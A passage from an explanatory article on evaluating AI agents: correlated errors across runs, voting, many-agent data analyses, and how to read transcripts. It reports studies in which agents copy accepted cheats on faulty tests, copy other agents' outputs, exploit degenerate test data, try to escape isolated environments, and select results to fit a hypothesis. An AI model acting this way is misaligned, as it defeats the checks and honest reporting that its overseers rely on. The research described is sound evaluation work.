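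Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. In the million-input test, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

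Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. About 68 percent of the possible trios never failed. The other 32 percent averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average for a single program, presumably because two of their three members had the same fault. Someone who saw a trio's members agree couldn't tell which group the trio belonged to.

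### When voting and averaging help

Voting can therefore improve answers even when errors are correlated. The usual method with language models is self-consistency, which samples many answers to a question and keeps the most common one. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning answered 37.5 percent of AIME questions correctly on a single attempt and 44 percent by majority vote. On GPQA, voting raised its accuracy from 55 to 58 percent. The gain was probably larger on AIME because wrong answers there can be spread across hundreds of numbers, while GPQA offers only three wrong options.

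Voting helps on questions where the right answer is the most common one and hurts on the rest. On a question with two options, a vote among 25 independent runs is right 85 percent of the time if single runs are right 60 percent of the time, but only 15 percent of the time if single runs are right 40 percent of the time. Voting raises average accuracy if the right answer is the most common one on enough of the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that voting improved the overall accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, on GPQA. On the 37 hardest questions, where single answers were right about 13 percent of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points.

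Agreement also helps decide where to spend money. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling a question once a consensus appears. It needed an average of 20 answers per question instead of 50 and made no more errors. Such a rule saves money when more samples wouldn't change the majority answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Averaging forecasts, instead of voting, can improve them. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* describes a test on 1,367 questions about future events. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Two Claude Opus 4.6 runs each scored 0.130. Averaging their forecasts with those of a Gemini 3.1 Pro run and a GPT-5.4 run gave 0.125. Part of this gain may come from mixing models, so the result doesn't show how much repeating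 one model would help. Each Opus run cost about $0.55 per question.

Averaging forecasts is safer than voting because the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The average forecast's squared error is therefore never higher than the mean for the individual forecasts, and the improvement is larger when the forecasts disagree more.

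Averaging can't remove an error that the runs share, though. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass an environmental bill by the end of 2025. One run never searched for the climate summit that Brazil was about to host, and gave the bill a 30 percent chance. The other found it and gave the bill 35 percent. The bill passed. The average forecast, 32.5 percent, has a squared error of 0.456, about the same as the average squared error of the two runs, because both forecasts were far too low.

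### Runs that influence one another

In the cases so far, runs shared errors without seeing each other's answers. If later runs can see earlier ones, agreement may provide almost no evidence that an answer is right. In the five-option example, suppose the second and third runs each copy the first run's answer 90 percent of the time and otherwise work independently. Both will then match the first answer 92 percent of the time if it is right and 83 percent of the time if it is wrong. Three matching answers therefore raise confidence from 60 percent to only 63 percent, compared with 98 percent if the runs were independent.

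Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how strongly agents influence each other in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

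When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In the first experiment, all the cheating agents wrote their own code, so an experimenter comparing the programs' text might have thought the agents had reached the same approach independently.

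Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer checked submissions, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one agent planted in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

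The effect varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that the system had accepted. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Agents can also converge because they all receive the same instruction. In teams with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the teams that the system would accept code if it passed the tests they could see. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not get the sentence.

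Runs may share information without the experimenter intending it. Anthropic's agents read earlier runs' work in the git history, and agents analysing data have copied the example reports they were given. To keep runs separate, the experimenter has to start each one from a clean copy, without notes, caches or project history from other runs.

### What makes agreement stronger

Agreement is stronger evidence when the runs differ in ways that make them unlikely to share a mistake. The easiest way to do this is to change the prompt. If a conclusion stays the same across several wordings and a different order of options, it is less likely to depend on a quirk of one prompt. Changing the model can reveal more, as when the two *NIBench* agents reached opposite verdicts. But the nine models in Kohli's panel shared so many errors that even models from different developers may not make independent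 mistakes.

Replacing some of the most accurate models in a panel with less accurate ones can improve the panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels made more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. They chose the replacements using questions with known answers, so the gain could be smaller on new questions.

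Using different methods and data across runs can help more than using different models. In the opening billing example, the error message would have led all three runs to `format_address` almost as often if the bug had been elsewhere, so their agreement raised confidence only to 53 percent.

Suppose another run never sees the error message and instead follows one customer's record from the file to the printed invoice. Suppose also that this method identifies `format_address` 85 percent of the time when the bug is there and 10 percent of the time when it is elsewhere. A fourth vote for that function, from this run, then raises confidence to 91 percent. For a claim about patients, the equivalent is to repeat the analysis on people from another study, since reanalysing the same people can't show whether they were unusual.

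Checking the result directly is better still. A test that prints an invoice and compares its postcode with the customer's record would fail all three patches, no matter how many runs had agreed on them. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of many similar agents, recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside models with different training.

The check must not contain the same mistake as the agents' answers. If an agent misunderstands the task and then writes the tests, its patch can pass them and still be wrong. Using another model as the judge carries a similar risk. Kim and colleagues found that models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves when judging them, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

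If nobody can check the new answers, the experimenter can measure how often agreement is right on similar tasks with known answers. For example, a team could run its agent three times on each of 50 old bugs whose causes the team already knows. If all three runs agree on 30 of the bugs and are right about 24 of those, unanimous answers have been right 80 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 63 to 91 percent. As long as the new bugs resemble the old ones and the agent hasn't seen the old fixes, 80 percent is a far better estimate of the chance that the next unanimous answer is right than the 98 percent that independent errors would imply.

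## What do dozens of agents conclude from the same data?

Some questions have no answer key. An analyst testing whether a market has become more efficient has to decide what "efficient" means, which records to keep and which statistical model to fit, and competent analysts decide differently. Social scientists measure how much these decisions affect results with many-analyst studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. Because the teams share the same data, differences between their results come from the analysts.

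*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known study in which 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Such studies show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst, but not which analyst is right. They are also slow. The largest one in finance took 164 teams about 27 person-years, whereas a researcher can now run 150 agents in about a day.

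### 150 agents and one fund

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design of that finance study with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and tested six hypotheses about how trading in the fund changed between 2015 and 2024. For each hypothesis, the agent chose a measure and estimated its average change per year.

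The agents first worked alone, then revised their reports after written criticism from two AI reviewers, and then revised them again after reading the five highest-rated reports. The three stages cost $1,558 in total.

In the first stage, all 150 agents found that the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had narrowed. The middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points. The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly but didn't define trading volume. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1 percent a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6 percent a year. Both results are correct, because the fund's price rose so much that the dollar value of trading grew while the number of shares traded fell.

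Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares explained 95 percent of the variance in the volume estimates. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.25 points or less. Every volume estimate was statistically significant, so a reader could not tell from one agent's p-value that another agent would find the opposite.

Agents could disagree even after choosing the same measure. Many judged market efficiency by autocorrelation, the correlation between successive price changes, which is zero if past changes don't help predict the next one. The median trend was −0.6 percent a year among agents that tracked the correlation itself and +1.6 percent among those that tracked its distance from zero.

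The model affected these choices. For market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation and none of the Opus agents did. The agents also used a narrower range of methods than people did. All 150 estimated a trend by regression, while 58 percent of the human teams in the original study had used relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged regression. But Menkveld, who led the original study, and two colleagues later gave AI models the same instructions as the human teams, and those models also concentrated on a few approaches (*AI "Errors"*, Menkveld, 2026).

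The agents' disagreements can still indicate where people would disagree. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared repeated reanalyses by a language model with reanalyses by people, and found that the range of estimates varied from study to study in a broadly similar way for both.

### What three agents would have shown

If a team had asked only three agents, drawn at random from the 150, how trading volume changed, all three would have agreed 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). A real team would probably use a single model, which makes agreement more likely. Gao and Xiao also ran the first stage with 35 agents in OpenAI's Codex harness, and 34 of them counted shares. The table uses these proportions to calculate what three independent agents of each kind would report.

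| Agents | Share using dollars | All three find growth | All three find a decline | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 80% | 51% | 1% | 48% |
| Codex | 3% | 0% | 92% | 8% |

If one team ran Opus three times and another ran Codex three times, there is a 47 percent chance that each team's results would all agree in direction but the two teams would reach opposite conclusions. Each team's three estimates would be close together and statistically significant.

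On the quoted spread, three agents would have given the same answer as all 150. But a team with three matching reports can't tell from the reports whether its question is like the one about the spread or the one about volume. It has to check whether the key terms in the question have more than one reasonable meaning.

### Convergence by evidence and convergence by copying

The later stages tested whether the agents would come to agree. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the spread of estimates at each stage. The table shows this spread as the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year.

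| Hypothesis | Working alone | After peer review | After the top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Each agent received different criticism in peer review, and 42 percent changed a measure in response, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Across the six hypotheses, 28 percent of the estimates moved toward the median and 36 percent moved away from it.

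The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Four of the five used the same measure of price impact, which is how far trades move the price. Of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio, 58 switched to the measure in those four reports, and all 84 agents already using that measure kept it. Someone who saw only the final reports might conclude that the agents had worked out which measure was best, because 99 percent of them used the same one.

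The volume results suggest a different explanation. Two of the top reports measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars, 78 switched to shares, and of the 60 that had used shares, 41 switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the agents had compared the measures on their merits, the switching should have been largely in one direction. The overall spread didn't shrink, but agents using the same measure now agreed almost exactly. Among those counting shares, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.001 points, down from 0.11.

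Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mostly imitating the reports. The prompt may have contributed by encouraging changes for their own sake, since it asked for "another revised version". A stronger test would give some agents deliberately weak reports. Agents that converge because of evidence should reject a weak report's method, while agents that are copying will adopt it. Agreement reached by copying adds no evidence beyond the copied report.

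Agents can also copy results they weren't given. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, some agents found other agents' outputs on a shared file system and copied them. The researchers then put each agent in its own container. But isolated agents can still repeat what they learned in training. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published findings of the soccer study instead of analysing the data. If three isolated agents do that, their agreement shows only that the published result was in their training data.

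### Same estimates, opposite verdicts

Agents can produce similar estimates and still draw different conclusions from them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined estimates and conclusions separately. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed survey data 20 times to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already studied this question with the same data.

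The methods varied widely. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, while Codex fitted 18, about as many as a typical human team. No agent's model matched any of the sampled human models on all 174 recorded choices. The estimates were much more alike. For Claude Code, Codex and the human teams, most confidence intervals included zero, meaning no clear effect. Claude Code's estimates didn't differ significantly from the human ones on four of seven outcomes, and Codex's didn't on five, though this doesn't show that they were equivalent.

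The researchers then repeated the runs with an added instruction to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, but its estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

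At those rates, three Claude Code runs would all reject the hypothesis 73 percent of the time (0.9³) with the neutral prompt, and all support it 73 percent of the time with the added instruction. Agreement among three runs would therefore be better evidence about the prompt than about immigration.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support for the hypothesis, for example at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the added instruction, only 8 did. But the counts in the paper imply that at least 6 of those 8 runs still concluded that the hypothesis was supported, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. The agent also used its planned rules less often, citing them in ten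 conclusions under the neutral prompt and only two with the added instruction. An experimenter can avoid both problems by fixing the rule before the runs and having a script apply it to the estimates.

### What an assigned belief changes

In the same study, telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy had little effect. Claude Code's supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, and the average estimates hardly changed. The increases in supporting verdicts could easily be due to chance.

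Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much larger effect on the same question. They assigned agents either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, could see its earlier results, and then reported one of the hundred models. The pro-immigration agents reported more positive effects, and the gap between the two groups was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with those views. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real relationship to attitudes, the gap between the agents shrank but didn't disappear.

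The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which result to report. This may explain why the two studies disagree, since Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models that a run had fitted, while Miao and colleagues had each agent select one from a hundred. The studies also used different language models, so this explanation is uncertain.

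Reading the reports didn't expose the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of them, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 reports they checked. In one case, two agents got almost the same small negative estimates and responded in ways that are each reasonable taken alone. The anti-immigration agent treated the estimates as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates, and adjusted for those differences.

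Bertran and colleagues tested prompts and models on a larger scale, with nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets. They specified exactly which quantity to estimate, so runs could not disagree over choices such as whether to measure in dollars or shares. The prompts ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged a search for supporting results. The proportion of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two prompts, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. On two of the datasets, support rates also differed considerably between language models given the same prompt.

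An AI auditor read each run's full record and rejected 57 percent of the runs with the most extreme prompt and 21 percent of those with the sceptical one. Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between prompts but didn't remove them.

Researchers who simulate data know the right answer. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54 and 98 percent of the time. At 98 percent, three independent runs would all report a significant effect 94 percent of the time, even though none exists.

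### Listing the choices instead of adding runs

Adding runs is an inefficient way to discover alternative analyses, because an agent tends to repeat the same methods. If 1 in 35 Codex agents measures trading volume in dollars, it would take about 104 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one that does. Asking what "trading volume" could mean might reveal both the common measure and the rare one at once.

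The alternative is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the defensible choices, run the combinations and see which choices change the result. Miao and colleagues built an approximate one for the immigration question from their agents' logs for about $100. Of the 4,392 analyses that passed review, 71 percent gave a negative estimate. The middle 95 percent of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95 percent confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than sampling did.

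The map also showed where the disagreement came from. Analyses tended to give negative results when they used the number of immigrants living in a country, and positive results when they used new arrivals. This is more useful than knowing only that some agents disagreed, because readers can debate which measure suits the question. The 71 percent isn't the probability that the effect is negative, because all the analyses use the same data and the agents chose which analyses to run.

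Miao and colleagues use the map to calculate an "m-value" for a published result, which measures how unusual it is among the analyses that someone could have run:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the published one) and (share at or above it)

If researchers' published results were typical of the agents' map, 5 percent would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent of the human teams' results did. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods missing from the map, so some results may look extreme only because the agents tried too few methods.

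Gao and Xiao went further and had agents list the choices directly for ten published papers. One agent proposed between 138 and 266 options per paper. Another rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid and chose the significance test before seeing any results. A third ran the selected combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The median cost was $56 per paper, about as much as 18 first-stage runs in the trading experiment.

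For one paper, all 216 combinations gave a positive effect, as the paper had reported, but only 30 percent were statistically significant. The definition of the outcome mattered most. With the published definition, 58 percent of the distinct estimates were significant, compared with 2 percent under an alternative that the rating agent also considered valid. For another paper, 78 percent of the informative combinations gave an effect in the opposite direction from the published one. Repeating either paper's original analysis a hundred times would have reproduced the published result without showing how much it depended on the choice of analysis.

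The result depends on who lists the analysis options. All 150 agents in the trading experiment overlooked the method that most human teams had used, and a list by the same models might omit it too. When Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole procedure, its ratings agreed with the first set on 66 percent of the options that appeared on both lists, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. In the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed adjusting for an existing difference in trends between the groups. It found that 46 percent of the analyses supported the paper's claim, compared with 10 percent in the first procedure.

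Other studies also suggest that one list is not enough. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), several AI analysts looked for choices that would change published findings. For 41 of the 55 affected findings, only one analyst found such a choice. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) analysed each paper once, with a single agent rating the choices, and acknowledges that nobody knows how much the list would change if the analysis were repeated.

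More runs can help complete a list of the choices analysts face, provided someone examines what each run did and doesn't just count the conclusions. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) extracted the choices from the code of 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the soccer data. It found 17 choices that at least a quarter of the analyses faced and that analysts resolved differently, along with many rarer ones. Bertran and colleagues had earlier sorted the agents' choices into categories fixed in advance, and a third fitted none of them.

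## When is reading the outputs enough, and when does it mislead?

Reading the outputs is enough to show that an agent can do something, and it often reveals faults in an evaluation that don't show up in the scores. Reading is a poor way to judge how often something happens, or which of two similar agents is better, unless the reader takes the precautions of a careful experiment. The reader may look at the final output, such as a patch, or the transcript, which records each step of the run.

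### What scores leave out

A low score can come from a fault in the test setup. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) had agents answer chemistry questions by looking up values with tools. The model gpt-oss-20b scored 52 percent. The transcripts showed that when the model requested several lookups at once, the server often returned the request as plain text instead of carrying it out. On runs that the server handled correctly, the model scored 97 percent.

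A high score can come from a faulty task. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rewrite 30 small numerical programs to run fast on graphics chips. One program finds the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. In an early round, four models beat the researchers' estimate of the hardware's limit by a factor of 24 to 78. The test networks contained so many links of length zero that every shortest distance was zero, and the models had exploited this. When the researchers reran the agents on a network of measured internet delays, no solution beat the estimated limit.

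Transcripts also show how an agent reached its result. During the same study, a graphics chip failed, and 27 sessions ran entirely without a working one. The agents tested their code on the ordinary processor and estimated its speed. Of the 27 solutions, 23 still passed the checks. In nine sessions, an agent tried to escape from its isolated environment.

One clear case proves that a behaviour is possible but gives little information about how often it occurs. If a reader finds one escape attempt in 20 randomly chosen transcripts, the 95 percent interval for the rate is 0.1 to 25 percent.

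### Patches that pass the tests but aren't ready to use

METR has twice compared automatic tests with human judgement of agents' code. Its *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38 percent of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points.

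The researchers then chose one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of the 18 patches. They looked for five faults: missing or incorrect core functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other code quality problems. They considered a patch mergeable, meaning ready to add to the project, if it had none of these faults, but all 15 had at least one. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, and the researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these.

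Four patches are too few to estimate what share of test-passing patches are mergeable. Even if half were mergeable, a sample of four would include none of them 6 percent of the time. The reviewers also knew they were reading an agent's work, and they had no measure of how often they would reject good human work.

METR addressed these weaknesses in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, and most of the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and it removed leftover debugging files that might have counted against the agents. The maintainers could still have recognised some of the human patches or guessed who wrote a patch from the style of the code.

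The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them. Many of the rejected patches were probably near misses, because the maintainers judged the average human patch to be 90 percent of the way to being mergeable. To allow for this noise in the reviews, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would therefore score 50 percent.

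After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 24-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the standard error understates the uncertainty in its size, because METR treated the 68 percent acceptance rate as exact. With 47 patches, the true rate could be from 54 to 80 percent, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43 and 63 percent.

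METR only partly accounted for disagreement between maintainers. Two of the four came from scikit-learn, and METR divided that project's patches between them at random, so a strict maintainer was unlikely to penalise one model more than another. But no patch went to both, so the study doesn't show how often they would disagree. The other two projects had one maintainer each. The gap was 43 points for pytest and 18 for scikit-learn, and it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer. METR also found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue.

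The study did not establish whether the gap is growing. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. All five models date from 2025 or earlier and had one attempt with no feedback, so current agents may do better.

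### Where readers go wrong

**Small differences.** Suppose one agent skips its tests in 30 percent of runs and another in 40 percent. Someone who reads ten transcripts from each has a 40 percent chance of finding that the first agent skips tests at least as often as the second. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 350 transcripts per agent, even if the reader never made a mistake.

Reading transcripts can mislead about rates, because people tend to read the runs that look interesting, and those runs aren't typical. Even a comparison within the transcripts can mislead. In another experiment, Adeniji and colleagues gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15 percent of the time. For one model, runs that got a wrong result were about 26 points less accurate than runs that didn't. But agents that were already struggling used the calculator more,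 so they also got more wrong results. When the researchers compared runs only by whether the calculator's first result was wrong, which was random, the gap was 8.4 points.

A reader who knows which agent produced a transcript, and expects that agent to be better, can interpret an ambiguous step in its favour. Close involvement does not prevent misjudgment, as shown by the developers who misjudged their own speed with AI. Seeing a program's labels can also bias a reader. One of the researchers in the calculator study reviewed 90 transcripts with a program's labels visible, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in one step. Perfect agreement on those 67 final answers was therefore weak evidence that the program was right, although two blinded readers later confirmed its verdicts on 40 randomly chosen transcripts.

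**Criteria formed while reading.** After the first round of that review, the researchers improved their program for tracing what happened to the calculator's wrong results. Its agreement with the human reader about which wrong results mattered rose from 14 of 18 to 18 of 18 on the transcripts they had reviewed. They treat the new figure as an upper limit because they had used those transcripts to improve the program. The revision also cut the number of undecided cases for one model from 56 of 155 to 6 of 155, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

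Criteria fixed before reading any transcripts can miss important failures. Jarmak found that her early list of failure types left out the most common ones in her own transcripts. Readers can revise their criteria as they read, as long as they do the counting on new transcripts.

**Outputs can look alike but behave differently.** One of METR's 2025 tasks came from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data. The task was to add support for type aliases, which are alternative names for data types. The human's code and the agent's both find the type behind the alias and generate data for it, but the human's code first checks whether the user has registered a special rule for that alias. The agent's two lines of code look correct but lack this check, so they fail two of the tests.

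Reading code is still useful when you can run it, because each method finds faults that the other misses. In *Omokage*, an AI reader examined solutions that had passed every test and claimed to find 77 bugs. A separate agent then ran the code and reproduced 56 of them. It failed to reproduce 11, rejected 9 and couldn't test one. The researchers eventually marked 28 solutions as failed because of these bugs. Reading found real faults that the tests had missed, but about a quarter of the claims weren't confirmed.

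Reading an agent's closing summary requires particular caution because its verdict can change while its estimates stay almost the same, as happened in the immigration study.

### Saturation

Researchers who analyse interviews also have to decide how many to read. They label passages with short descriptions called codes and group the codes into themes. They usually stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. The sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for building theories from data, and researchers now use it much more widely to justify a sample size.

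Several studies have found that interviews reach saturation early. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes an analysis of 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa. The first 6 interviews contained 70 percent of the 114 themes, and the first 12 contained 92 percent. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022), a review of 23 articles, found that studies based on real interviews reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. In most of these studies the interviewees were similar to one another, and the result holds best for narrow questions.

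Rare themes take much longer to find. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, re-examined five studies with 30 to 70 interviews each. It took 15 to 23 interviews to find 90 percent of the codes, but new ones kept appearing until the last or nearly the last interview. Around half of the late codes came up in only one interview. The percentages are somewhat circular because, as Guest and colleagues point out, any set of interviews reaches 100 percent by the end, since the total leaves out themes that further interviews would have added.

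In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object to the idea of saturation for the kind of analysis they practise. They argue that researchers create themes by interpreting the data, so there is no fixed set of themes to find. They also suspect that authors often invoke saturation as a "rhetorical device" to make a sample size look justified. Their first objection matters less for concrete events in a transcript, such as deleting a file, than for judgements such as whether the agent "really checked" its work.

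The way researchers look for new themes also affects whether they find any. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), a study of how developers deal with confusing bugs, reports saturation after 12 of 27 interviews. In the other 15, the researchers coded only passages relevant to their eight existing categories. They found 309 new codes but no new categories. Since they had set aside the passages most likely to suggest a new category, finding none is weak evidence of saturation.

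For agent transcripts, saturation is a reasonable guide to common behaviours but a poor guide to rare failures. Twelve random transcripts will almost certainly include a behaviour that occurs in half of all runs, but have a 54 percent chance of missing one that occurs in 5 percent. A stopping rule such as "three transcripts in a row with nothing new" is very weak, because a behaviour that is absent from three runs could still plausibly occur in up to 63 percent of all runs.

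Researchers who study agents use saturation to decide when to stop reading transcripts. For *AgentRx* (2026), people read transcripts until new ones showed no new kinds of failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security faults in software written by agents, required two consecutive batches of 50 transcripts that produced no new codes (labels for patterns in the transcripts). By the rule of three, if those 100 transcripts were a random sample, at most about 3 percent of further ones would produce a new code. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes an automated version that reads 30 transcripts at a time and stops when the rate of new codes is low for two rounds. Its developers chose the threshold partly because lower ones took too much computing.

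The number of behaviours that have appeared in only one transcript is a better guide to whether further reading will reveal new ones than a series of uneventful transcripts. Dividing that number by the number of transcripts read gives an estimate of how many new behaviours the next transcript will add, a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If six behaviours have each appeared in just one of 30 transcripts, the reader can expect about one new behaviour in the next five. This estimate applies only to more runs of the same kind, so a new model, harness or set of tasks requires reading new transcripts.

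Jarmak passes on advice to begin with at least 100 transcripts, and notes that nobody has tested that number.

### Rubric, random sample, blinding

Before they start, readers need a written rubric that defines what counts as the thing they are measuring, such as METR's five yes-or-no questions. Even a detailed rubric can leave room for disagreement. For *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), three people used the same rubric to rate 28 transcripts of models looking for money laundering. On one step, matching the evidence to a suspicious pattern, they passed 54, 68 and 96 percent of the transcripts. One reader marked this step as failed if the model's final verdict was wrong, while the other two gave credit for spotting the right features regardless of the verdict. Readers can find such differences by rating a few practice transcripts together, and then clarify the rubric before they rate the real ones.

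The experimenter should select the transcripts at random. If 20 of 100 random transcripts show a behaviour, its rate is probably between 13 and 29 percent. The highest-scoring runs and the strangest failures are still worth reading separately, since runs that break the rules can be concentrated among the top scores, but those extra transcripts shouldn't count toward the rate.

The third step is blinding, which means hiding from the reader which agent produced each transcript. Someone else removes the agents' names and any other identifying details, then mixes the transcripts together. To check the blinding, the reader can guess which agent produced each one. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the experimenter should say so when reporting the result.

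### Two readers and kappa

A second reader shows how much the result depends on who reads the outputs. For *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, two people classified each of 35 suspected faults as real, partly real or a false alarm.

| First reader | Second: real | Second: partly real | Second: false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 19 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| Partly real | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
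| False alarm | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 9 | 35 |

They agreed on 19 + 3 + 6 = 28 cases, or 80 percent. But two people who both call most cases real will often agree by luck. If their judgements were unrelated, both would call a case real 37.6 percent of the time (23/35 × 20/35). The same calculation gives 2.0 percent for "partly real" and 5.9 percent for "false alarm", so they would agree 45.4 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

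kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

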